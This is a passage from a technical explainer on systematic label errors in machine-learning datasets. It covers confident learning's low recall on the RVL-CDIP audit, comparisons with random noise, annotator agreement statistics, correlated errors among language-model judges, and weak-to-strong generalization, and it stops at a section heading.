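The developers of confident learning say it does find systematic errors. Northcutt (2023), in *Automatically Find and Fix Data & Label Errors in ML Datasets*, contrasts these with random label flipping and gives the example of a fox, which is much more likely to be labelled "dog" than "cow". MIT's lecture also calls such class-dependent errors "systematic", but it doesn't cover input-dependent noise. Confident learning can fail, according to the lecture, on very hard examples, at noise rates of 70% or more, or with an unsuitable model. The lecture doesn't mention errors that the model has learned.

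Northcutt and colleagues, who developed confident learning, found evidence of class-dependent errors when they ran it on the ImageNet training set. The method counted 645 images labelled "projectile" as missiles, which was the most common confusion it found. It also counted 433 images labelled "missile" as projectiles and 539 labelled "tub" as bathtubs.

Many of these labels aren't clearly wrong. A missile is a kind of projectile and a bathtub is a kind of tub, but ImageNet allows only one label per image. Northcutt and colleagues list these pairs as problems with the classes themselves. They also checked a random sample of 500 flagged ImageNet images and found a problem with 58%, counting overlapping classes and images of several objects as well as wrong labels.

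Even if all 645 labels were wrong, the method could find them only because many similar images had the label "missile". It counts an image only if the predicted probability for "missile" reaches the threshold for that class, and the model had to learn to make such predictions from those similar images. If the labellers had called every missile on a launch pad a projectile, the model would have learned to do the same, and the method would not have counted those images.

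### From a minority to a majority

Whether a method can find an error therefore depends on how many similar inputs have the same wrong label. Suppose labellers mark a share *w* of white dogs "cat", chosen at random, and label everything else correctly. The best possible model then gives each white dog a probability of *w* for "cat" and 1 − *w* for "dog". The table compares confident learning with a simple rule that flags every label that differs from the most probable class.

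| Share of white dogs labelled "cat" | Wrong labels | Wrong labels flagged by the simple rule | Correct labels flagged by the simple rule | Threshold for "dog" in confident learning | Labels flagged by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 30% | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 50% | 2,500 | tie | tie | 0.97 | 0 |
| 70% | 3,500 | 0 | 1,500 | 0.98 | 0 |
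| 90% | 4,500 | 0 | 500 | 0.99 | 0 |

The simple rule finds every wrong label if fewer than 50% of the white dogs are labelled "cat", but above 50% it flags only correct labels. Removing the flagged photographs would then make the data worse. At 70%, for example, removing them would leave 3,500 white dogs, all labelled "cat", which is a smaller version of case B.

As *w* rises, the training loss for the wrong label falls below the loss for the correct one at the same point. When *w* is 30%, the loss is 1.20 for a white dog labelled "cat" and 0.36 for one labelled "dog". When *w* is 70%, these figures are reversed.

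Confident learning misses the errors even at an error rate of 10%, where they should be easy to find. Its threshold for "dog" is the average predicted probability of "dog" over all photographs with that label. Most of these show other dogs, which have a probability of 1, so the threshold is 0.99. A white dog has a probability of only 0.9, which is below the threshold. In this example, confident learning can flag the wrong labels only if *w* is no greater than 1 minus the threshold. Real predictions are less certain, which lowers the threshold and makes the method more sensitive. If the threshold fell to 0.8, the method would find the wrong labels on white dogs up to an error rate of 20%.

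A high threshold also helps avoid flagging correct labels. In the mixed case, the simple rule flags 4,500 labels, of which half are wrong labels on other dogs and half are correct labels on white dogs. Confident learning flags only the 2,250 wrong ones. Neither method flags any of the 2,750 wrong labels on white dogs.

When between 50% and 100% of white dogs are labelled "cat", the inconsistency of their labels is still a sign that something is wrong. At 90%, the loss is 2.30 for white dogs labelled "dog", 0.11 for those labelled "cat" and zero for all other photographs. Someone who looked through the photographs with the highest losses would first see 500 correctly labelled white dogs and might work out what had happened, but an automatic rule would delete them. At 100%, all white dogs have the same wrong label, so there is no inconsistency to notice.

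The size of the mislabelled group also matters. Twenty mislabelled white dogs would be too few to fill a neighbourhood of 235. If the remaining neighbours were correctly labelled dogs, about 92% of each white dog's neighbours would have a different label, and the method would find the errors as easily as random ones. That share stays above half until the group has almost 120 members.

The objection from the developers of confident learning may therefore hold for most human errors. Zhu and colleagues roughly estimate that the most probable label is wrong for very few inputs in CIFAR-10N. But tests with artificial errors often avoid the harder cases by design. Xia and colleagues included input-dependent errors but limited the noise rate to 40% so that correct labels would remain the most common in each class. Results like theirs are a poor guide to recall on real data, where wrong labels can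 outnumber correct ones for some kinds of input.

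## How many errors do cleaning methods miss in real datasets?

To measure a cleaning method's recall on real errors, people have to check every label by hand, including those the method didn't flag. Larson and Leach organised such a review for all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents. Confident learning found less than a quarter of the errors that the reviewers found in the RVL-CDIP test set.

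### A review of 400,000 pages

RVL-CDIP is a standard benchmark for document classification. Its pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and each has one of 16 labels, such as "letter", "memo", "invoice" or "budget". The benchmark does not define these categories. Library staff probably assigned the original labels, but there is no record of who did.

Larson and Leach had to write labeling criteria before anyone could count errors. They read 1,000 training pages from each category to see what it contained, and revised the criteria as the review went on. When one type of document appeared in two categories, they sometimes assigned it to the category where it was more common. For example, 8.8% of the budget pages they read were images of checks, compared with 3.8% of the invoice pages. Under the criteria, a check labeled "invoice" is therefore an error, and the correct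 label is "budget".

Seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years comparing every page with the criteria for its category. The project lead looked again at every label they rejected or were unsure about, and at a sample of those they accepted. The reviewers found three kinds of error:

- 3.84% of pages belonged in a different category.
- 5.17% didn't fit any of the 16 categories.
- 1.49% fit their recorded category and at least one other.

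Together these make up 10.5% of the collection, although pages of the last kind have a correct label and are counted because other labels would also be correct. The reviewers remained unsure about another 0.98%.

The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Many errors ran in one direction. The reviewers moved 3,878 pages out of "letter", of which 3,253 (83.9%) were memos, but moved only 92 pages from "memo" to "letter". Budgets and invoices were confused in both directions, and the reviewers changed 1,846 invoice labels to "budget" and 1,499 budget labels to "invoice".

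Errors can consistently replace one label with another without being systematic. By the review's counts, about 12% of the memos in the collection had the label "letter". If these were a random 12%, they would resemble case A, in which a random 10% of the dogs have the label "cat", and a good model could expose the errors. The errors are systematic if they fall on particular kinds of page.

Text-recognition software found the phrase "image not available" on 494 pages that were placeholders for missing documents. No category is correct for a placeholder, but 375 of them had the label "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 predicted "advertisement" for every one of the 54 placeholders in the test set. A rule that flags every label that differs from the prediction would flag the 11 placeholders with other labels, suggest "advertisement" as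 the correction, and accept the incorrect "advertisement" label on the other 43.

Classifiers may learn less obvious patterns from the identification codes stamped on the pages during the lawsuits. These codes appear on 92% of the pages, and a classifier that uses only the codes predicts the recorded label with 69% accuracy. Larson and Leach found that models trained on the original labels use the codes mostly on pages with wrong labels. A code has no bearing on whether a page is a letter or a memo, but pages with similar codes may have come from the same files and received their labels together. If so, the codes would work like the green carpet in the dog show photographs.

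### What confident learning found

Larson and Leach ran cleanlab with its default settings on the 40,000 test pages, using predictions from 11 types of model trained on the original training labels. They counted unsure labels as wrong for this comparison, which gave 4,719 wrong labels, or 11.8%. The table lists five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy on recorded labels | Estimated share of wrong labels | Recall | Precision |
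|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 88.7% | 3.4% | 16.4% | 44.9% |
| VGG-16 | 91.3% | 6.0% | 22.8% | 42.6% |
| BERT | 92.3% | 5.3% | 22.5% | 47.6% |
| LayoutLM | 93.4% | 4.5% | 20.6% | 52.1% |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 2.0% | 10.5% | 57.1% |

Across 11 models, confident learning estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, and it flagged 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels that were actually wrong. Removing every page flagged using predictions from VGG-16, the model with the highest recall, would only reduce the share of wrong labels from 11.8% to about 9.7%.

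LayoutLMv3 was the most accurate model and caught the fewest errors, as one would expect if it had learned the errors best. But the other ten models show no clear trend. For example, SqueezeNet was the least accurate and had the third-lowest recall.

The default settings explain only part of the low recall. The simple rule, which flags every label that differs from the prediction, caught 23.5% to 38.4% of the errors with similar precision. Larson and Leach also ranked the pages by cleanlab's label-quality score and took the 4,719 most suspicious, matching the total number of wrong labels. Between 34.5% and 40.0% of these pages had wrong labels, about three times as many as in a random selection. The scores are useful for choosing which pages to check first, but checking only those 4,719 would still miss at least 60% of the errors.

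The flags also gave a misleading picture of where the errors were:

| Category | Wrong labels according to the review | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7% | 5.6% | 12.3% |
| Budget | 21.3% | 5.2% | 14.9% |
| Form | 16.5% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Email | 11.1% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Presentation | 6.3% | 9.0% | 40.2% |
| Résumé | 1.5% | 1.6% | 32.0% |

The figures are averages over all the models. Someone using the flags to decide which category to fix first would choose presentations over letters, although letters had almost five times as many errors.

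A more accurate classifier might find even fewer errors. The model LayoutLLM has the highest reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP, 98.8%, so its predictions differ from only about 480 of the 40,000 test labels. The review found 4,317 errors in the test set, excluding unsure cases. Even if all 480 differences were among those errors, LayoutLLM would still reproduce the wrong label for 89% of them.

For most models, the label errors reduce accuracy more on new documents than on the benchmark's own test set. Larson and Leach retrained models on the corrected labels and tested them on 1,002 pages from other sources. The accuracy of seven image classifiers rose by 10.0 to 15.7 points on these pages, but by no more than 4.0 points on the RVL-CDIP test set. LayoutLMv3's accuracy on the new pages rose from 83.7% to 97.2%, almost entirely because it recognised more of the handwritten ones. With the original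 labels, it recognised 16% to 31% of the handwritten pages, depending on the training run, and classified most of the others as letters, memos, presentations or scientific reports. With the corrected labels, it recognised 93%.

### Limits of the audit

The 10.5% figure depends on criteria that Larson and Leach wrote after the dataset was created, and they acknowledge that another team would draw some boundaries differently, especially between letters and memos. Their annotators' agreement was 0.74 on Fleiss's κ, a version of Cohen's κ for more than two annotators, so people using the same criteria sometimes disagreed. The true rate under these criteria is probably a little higher than 10.5%, because the project lead rechecked every rejected label but only some of the accepted ones.

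About half the errors are on pages with no correct category, which could make them harder to find because a model has no better label to predict. Confident learning's recall on these pages was 10.3% to 22.3%, only slightly lower than the 11.1% to 26.1% on pages with a corrected category. The lack of a correct category therefore doesn't explain why it missed so many errors.

Larson and Leach tested confident learning only on the test set, but people usually clean training sets. Their predictions were also less independent than they seem, because about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set, often the same form with different entries. If both copies have the same wrong label, a model can learn the error from the training copy and repeat it on the test copy.

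The biggest gap is that nobody has added random errors to a corrected version of RVL-CDIP at the original error rate and measured how many confident learning would find. Larson and Leach attribute the low recall to systematic errors, and the placeholder pages show that models do learn some of these, but some of the low recall may be due to the difficulty of the task. Larson and Leach describe their conclusion about confident learning as a hypothesis with good support from one collection.

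### Counting errors from a sample

In an earlier study, Larson and his colleagues estimated the error rate from 16,000 training pages. They found errors on 8.1% of the pages and several valid labels on another 1.7%, for a total of 9.8%. In the full review, the total for the training set was 10.45%. The earlier estimate was about 0.7 points too low, somewhat more than its sampling error of about 0.4 points.

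Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category see more borderline pages, and that some patterns are only noticeable across many documents. The reviewers had also become more familiar with the collection, so the two estimates differ in more than the number of pages. Reading 5% of the training set gave a much better estimate of the error rate than confident learning did on the test set.

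### Human and random errors in photographs

The RVL-CDIP audit has no comparison with random errors, but Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide one for photographs in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. They ran confident learning on several image collections, some with errors made by people and some with artificial errors. Confident learning's recall can be calculated from their results as the share of examples flagged, times the precision, divided by the share of labels that are wrong.

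| Labels | Wrong labels | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote of three workers | 8.3% | 64% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10N, single worker | 16.5% | 82% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform random errors | 20.3% | 97% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, errors between paired classes | 20.1% | 67% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4% | 81% | 93% |
| Food-101N, labels from web searches | 19.2% | 48% | 46% |
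| Food-101, uniform random errors | 39.8% | 87% | 80% |

Confident learning missed 18% of the errors made by single workers but only 3% of the uniform random errors, although the noise rates were similar. It missed more than a third of the errors left after a majority vote. Voting removes many of the scattered mistakes, so the remaining errors are more likely to be on images that mislead several people.

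The fourth row makes it harder to say why human errors are more difficult to find. In that test, Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in some classes to a fixed partner class, for example from "truck" to "automobile". These errors are class-dependent, but recall was still only 67%, lower than for the single workers. Human errors may therefore be hard to find at least partly because they favour particular wrong classes.

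Recall on CIFAR-10N was nevertheless much higher than on RVL-CDIP. Workers may have disagreed often enough that the correct label was usually still the most common one for similar images, as Zhu and colleagues estimated. The model had also trained on ImageNet first, so it had already learned to recognize some animals and vehicles from other data.

Li and colleagues propose a different detector for models that have already memorised their wrong labels. It identifies which of the network's weights an example would change in further training, and compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class. It flags the example if the pattern fits better after the label is changed to the most similar other class. The results show the same gap, with the detector finding about 94% of the uniform random errors at a noise rate of 20%, but only 68% of the single workers' errors and about half of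 those left after the majority vote.

Cleaning can still improve a model even when it misses errors. When Li and colleagues removed the examples that their detector flagged and retrained the network, test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.6 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples made little difference. However, the comparison favors cleaning because the original networks had trained long enough to fit almost all the wrong labels. Stopping their training earlier would probably have avoided some of the lost accuracy.

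### Would another detector do better?

In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) described detectors by three design choices: whether the model has trained on the example it judges, how the method measures disagreement with the label, and how it combines measurements from different points in training. They tested combinations of these choices on image and tabular data with artificial and real label errors.

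No combination was best everywhere. The most reliable one averages the model's predicted probabilities throughout training, then compares the recorded label with the most probable other label, much like area under the margin. Out-of-sample predictions didn't consistently help, except in confident learning.

To compare methods fairly, Pickler and colleagues let each one flag as many examples as the dataset has wrong labels, then measure the share of errors it misses. In the ranking test on RVL-CDIP, which used the same procedure, the share missed was between 60.0% and 65.5%.

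Pickler and colleagues tuned their classifiers on validation data with noisy labels, because clean validation data would require checking labels by hand. Most users also lack clean validation data. As in case B, tuning on noisy labels favours classifiers that have learned any systematic errors.

### When cleaning doesn't improve the score

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) examines the labels of 870,514 apps. Researchers had checked twice whether each app was in the Google Play store, and labelled those that had disappeared "removed" and the others "stable". A model trained on these labels is supposed to predict which apps break Google's rules, but some of the labels are wrong for that purpose. Some developers withdraw their own apps, and some spam apps stay in the store because nobody has caught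 them yet.

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues used three label-error detectors. The first flags apps with unusual features for their label, the second flags apps whose five nearest neighbours mostly have the other label, and the third flags apps whose label differs from an out-of-sample prediction. They removed the flagged apps from the training set, retrained the model and measured its AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen "removed" app above a randomly chosen "stable" one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

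| Apps removed from the training set | Number | AUC on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7908 |
| Unusual features | 30,430 | 0.7882 |
| Neighbours disagree | 162,690 | 0.7852 |
| Prediction disagrees | 185,451 | 0.7681 |
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | 0.7899 |
| Flagged by at least one detector | 275,254 | 0.7690 |

Cleaning never raised the AUC, and neither did changing the labels of the apps that all three detectors flagged. The detectors had removed apps that helped the model predict the recorded labels. The smaller training sets are unlikely to explain the lack of improvement, because a similar model trained on only 100,000 apps reached an AUC of 0.7937.

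Dobles Montalvan and colleagues didn't clean the test labels, some of which may have been wrong. A model that had become better at recognising rule-breaking apps could therefore still lose points for each app whose developer had withdrawn it voluntarily. The result shows that cleaning didn't help predict which apps disappear, but not whether it helped predict which apps break the rules.

They also trained a model on only the apps flagged by all three detectors. Its AUC on the test set was 0.25, far worse than guessing, and they take this as evidence of systematic errors in the labels. But two of the detectors flag apps whose labels contradict those of similar apps, so a model trained on the apps they flag would learn reversed patterns even if every label were correct. The third detector flags apps only for unusual features, and a model trained on those apps had an AUC of 0.60, which supports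 this explanation.

Ratings from independent security tools are better evidence. Among "removed" apps that two such tools also rated as risky, the detectors flagged fewer than expected, at as little as 0.43 times the expected rate. This suggests that the detectors found some apps that had disappeared for other reasons. The ratings did not similarly support the detectors' flags on "stable" apps.

### Errors concentrated in one group of people

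Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) note in *Fault Lines* that automated cleaning can make models less fair as well as less accurate, citing earlier work that includes a 2023 paper by Guha and colleagues. In their own experiments, they measured how much harm errors do when concentrated in one group, such as people in poverty or of a particular race. They compared these errors with random ones in 15 datasets on subjects such as health, income and unemployment. To create the concentrated errors, they flipped 30% of the group's labels, mostly in one direction, which made about 7% of all labels wrong.

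These concentrated errors reduced the AUC of one neural network, a ResNet, by 4.4% on average. Random errors caused a similar reduction (5.0%) only when they affected 30% to 40% of all labels. Other models kept their overall performance but became less fair. In the unemployment data, one network's positive predictions were correct more often for one group than for the other, and the concentrated errors made this difference eight times as large. Random errors sometimes changed the differences between groups too, widening some and narrowing others.

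One dataset in *Fault Lines* shows how cleaning could make such errors worse, though the experiments don't test cleaning. Jackson and colleagues changed some labels for people in poverty from "hypertension" to "no hypertension". Suppose 60 of 100 poor people with the same recorded features have hypertension. If 30% of those 60 are mislabeled, 42 people are labeled "hypertension" and 58 are labeled "no hypertension", 18 of them wrongly. A well-trained model now predicts "no hypertension" for all 100.

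The simple rule would then flag the 42 correct "hypertension" labels and none of the 18 wrong ones. Confident learning would do the same if its threshold for "no hypertension" were 0.58 or lower, and would otherwise flag nobody. Removing the 42 flagged people from the data would make it look as if no poor person with these features had hypertension.

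## Do more annotators or other models catch errors that are shared?

A second annotator exposes a wrong label only if they label that input correctly. Voting therefore removes mistakes that differ between annotators but keeps those that most annotators make on the same inputs. Language models share many of their mistakes, so a panel of them is much less useful than a panel of the same size whose members make independent mistakes. A model that wasn't involved in the labelling still catches some errors.

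### Counting votes

Suppose nine annotators label each photograph "dog" or "cat", and each of them is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least five of them happen to err on the same photograph. With C(9, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* annotators out of nine, the probability of that is

Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 5 to 9,

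which is about 2%. If all nine err on the same photographs, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and eight of the annotators add nothing.

Real panels usually fall somewhere in between. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of two annotators, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The average of *n* votes then has 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times the variance it would have if the votes were independent. So *n* votes carry as much information as

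*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Nine votes are worth two if 1 + 8*r* = 4.5, which means that *r* is about 0.44. Adding annotators hardly helps at that point, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.3.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that this number does not predict how often the majority is right. In each row of the table below, every annotator is wrong 20% of the time.

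| Pattern of errors | Effective votes | Majority wrong | All nine wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9 | 2% | almost never |
| All nine copy one annotator on a random 44% of photographs and err independently on the rest | 2 | 10% | 9% |
| Each is wrong 55% of the time on a difficult 36% of photographs and never on the others | 2 | 23% | 0.2% |
| All err on the same photographs | 1 | 20% | 20% |

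On the difficult photographs, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single annotator, because more annotators choose the wrong answer than the right one. The same happens with white dogs in the mixed case from earlier, where labellers mark 55% of white dogs and 5% of other dogs as cats. If nine labellers vote on each photograph, the errors on other dogs almost disappear, but 62% of white dogs are now labelled "cat". The number of wrong labels falls from 5,000 to about 3,100, nearly all on white dogs. With 101 labellers, the share of white dogs labelled "cat" rises to 84%. Voting lowers the noise rate in this case, but it also brings the training set closer to case B and removes the inconsistency that might have helped someone notice the errors.

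### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers often judge labels by how well the annotators agree. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews the common measures. The simplest is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, *P*ₒ. Two annotators who both answer "cat" most of the time will often agree by chance, so Cohen's κ subtracts the agreement expected from how often each of them uses each label, *P*ₑ:

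κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ).

Fleiss's κ averages agreement over all pairs of annotators. Krippendorff's α is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it also works when annotators skip some items or use a numerical scale.

None of these formulas contains the true label. Suppose two labellers each label the 100,000 photographs of cats and dogs. In case A, each independently mislabels a tenth of the dogs, so they agree on every cat and on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the dogs, or 91% of all photographs. Each uses "dog" 45% of the time and "cat" 55%, so *P*ₑ is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and κ is 0.82. In the mixed case, κ is 0.86. In case B, both labellers think white dogs are cats, so they never disagree and κ is 1. Each labeller mislabels 5% of the photographs in all three cases, but κ is highest where the errors do the most damage. In Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, patterned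 errors misled a network even at respectable values of κ.

James argues that agreement shows consistency, not correctness. Annotators can agree because their guidelines are biased or too simple, or because a tight deadline pushes them all towards the same superficial judgement.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, suggest also checking whether annotators agree with themselves. They had 16 people label 200 short texts, mostly chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, then label them again two weeks later. People repeated their own answer 74% of the time and matched another person's answer 67% of the time. Abercrombie and colleagues interpret high agreement between people with low self-consistency as a sign of systematic errors, by which they mean something like mass careless answering. The labellers in case B agree with each other and with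 themselves, so the scheme would class their labels as straightforward and of good quality.

### Different models, same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to label data and check labels, and some keep only the examples on which several models agree. This works if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on a leaderboard with 71 models and 42% on another with 349. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

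In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how shared errors affect a panel of models. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had labelled, and treated the majority label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. On a second task, picking the better of two answers to a prompt, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine votes were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

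On the sentence pairs, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. The shared errors followed a pattern. About half of the mistakes on the 51 pairs were answers of "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of all pairs.

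Rewording the prompt or making the answers more random changed almost nothing. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Keeping only the best model from each family didn't help either, because the three most similar pairs of models all came from different companies.

Kohli also tested alternatives to majority voting. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone and gives more weight to judges who seem reliable. It assumes that judges err independently, so it can mistake a shared error for the truth and give less weight to judges who disagree with it. On the sentence pairs, it did slightly worse than a plain majority vote. Across four datasets, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent voting would achieve. However, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites another study in which a method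 that models the correlations between judges did help.

Hossain and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models and found stronger dependence. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers about 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar figures for numerical forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) does so for smaller models' rough estimates of quantities.

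| Task | Votes | Error correlation | Effective votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| Which answer is better? | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | Kohli |
| Which answer is better? (six newer models) | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Which answer is better? (the three models above) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 (from the formula) | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |
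| Estimates of quantities | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* |

Some of this correlation could come from errors in the answer key, because every model that correctly answers a mislabelled question appears to make the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports an audit that found possible errors in 5.5% of the key. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so a faulty key isn't the main cause there. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of their reference labels at random, the correlation barely changed, but random flips don't test the effect of systematic errors in the key.

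People seem to share fewer errors than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But Kohli's comparison favours people, because it treats the majority label from those same people as the correct answer. A mistake that most of them made would count as correct, and any model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

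Average correlation can also hide the worst cases, as the table of nine annotators showed. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice what a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted. No voting scheme can solve those problems, because none of the models gives the correct answer. (A few of the 17 may have a wrong answer key, which would also make every good model fail.) In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, so a filter that kept only unanimous labels would have kept all 172 errors.

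### One model checking another's labels

A label checker does the most good when its errors differ from the labeller's. Suppose both choose between two labels and each is wrong with probability *q*. They are both wrong with probability *q*² + *rq*(1 − *q*), so the checker repeats a share

*q* + *r*(1 − *q*)

of the labeller's errors and catches the rest. If *q* is 20% and the errors are independent, the checker misses 20% of the wrong labels. If *r* is 0.44, it misses 55%.

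Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated less accurate models, especially models from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A label checker that worked the same way would approve shared errors and flag some correct labels.

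The results from Hossain and colleagues also show that an outside model can catch errors. The errors of frontier models and of small open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a correlation of only 0.07, compared with 0.42 between frontier models from different companies. Those averages give a rough idea of how each kind of model would do at checking a frontier model's labels, if frontier models are right 89% of the time and the small ones 66%:

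| Checker | Wrong labels caught | Flagged labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's frontier model | 52% | 50% |
| Small open-weight model | 57% | 18% |
| Frontier model with independent errors (hypothetical) | 89% | 50% |

The small model catches slightly more errors, but it also flags many correct labels as wrong because it is often wrong itself. A coin flip would be uncorrelated with every labeller and would catch half of the errors, so a low correlation isn't enough to make a checker useful.

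Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83 but majority accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, because Hossain and colleagues counted ties as wrong and only the six-model panel could tie. The three strongest models alone reached 93.3%.

Disagreement is more useful for finding suspect labels than for correcting them. In one of Chen's tests, 15 models answered difficult multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 85% of them correctly, and for 97% of them at least one model was right. So some other model had the correct answer for about four fifths of the best model's errors, though occasionally by luck. On an easier mix of questions, Chen trained several programs to choose which model to trust for each question, but they did almost no better than always using the best model.

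A person could settle the disagreements, but there may be a lot of them. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and those pairs contained about 250 of the majority's 280 errors. Checking them all by hand would catch about 90% of the errors, but it would mean reading 68% of the data. It would also miss the other 10%, because the judges were unanimous on those pairs.

### When a student outgrows its teacher

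Instead of checking a weaker model's labels, a stronger model can train on them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied whether it would then copy the errors. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the results. They also trained the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling, and measured the share of the gap that the student recovered:

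(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy)/(ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, a score of 0.5. Burns and colleagues found roughly this result on language tasks, with GPT-4 as the student and a teacher at the level of GPT-2. When they changed the training to encourage confident predictions, the student recovered nearly 80% of the gap. The results were much poorer for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

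The teacher's errors depended on the input, so they were systematic. The student could avoid some of them because it had already learned a great deal from other text. The learner in case B had no such knowledge. A model that already tells dogs from cats by their shape needs the labels only to learn which distinction to make. It can fit 95% of the labels in case B with what it knows, and has to learn the white-coat rule as an exception.

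Whether the student learns that exception depends partly on how long it trains. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed simplified image networks and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training. Further training can make the student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises other theories, which explain this correction by the student's greater capacity or by constraints that stop it from fitting every label.

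Which errors the student can copy also matters. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the student can represent only certain patterns, so it filters out any part of the teacher's errors that doesn't fit them. Equally accurate teachers can therefore produce students of different quality. A student that couldn't represent coat colour, for example, couldn't copy the errors in case B. A stronger student can usually represent more patterns, including wrong ones, so using one doesn't by itself prevent copied errors.

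Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teacher models misled by a feature that usually accompanies the right answer, such as the pasture behind most cows. Cows in deserts are a minority group in this example. The student outperforms the teacher, given enough labels, when the minority group makes up the same share of both models' training data. If the shares differ, the student may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage shrinks with the square of the difference. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved results on several image benchmarks.

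These results don't extend to case B. In the theory, the teacher's training labels are correct apart from random noise, and its errors come from having too few examples. A teacher trained on mislabelled white dogs would repeat the error however many examples it had. If the student picked up the same rule, it would be confident about white dogs, so retraining on confident examples would keep their wrong labels.

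*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still perform worse than those trained on correct ones. It proposes a separate model that uses a network's internal activity to decide which weak labels to trust. Burns and colleagues also caution that copying the labeler's errors may be harder to avoid than their experiments suggest. Their students may have had no existing representation of how a small model errs, whereas future models will learn from labels written by people and will probably already have a detailed representation of how people behave.

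## What do systematic errors do to language models trained on large text corpora?

Language models learn the answers that occur most often in their training text, so they tend to repeat falsehoods that many writers share. Mistakes that vary from writer to writer do much less harm. Developers filter web text before training, but the usual filters measure how a text is written and not whether it is true, so a widespread falsehood can pass through them.

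### The next word as a label

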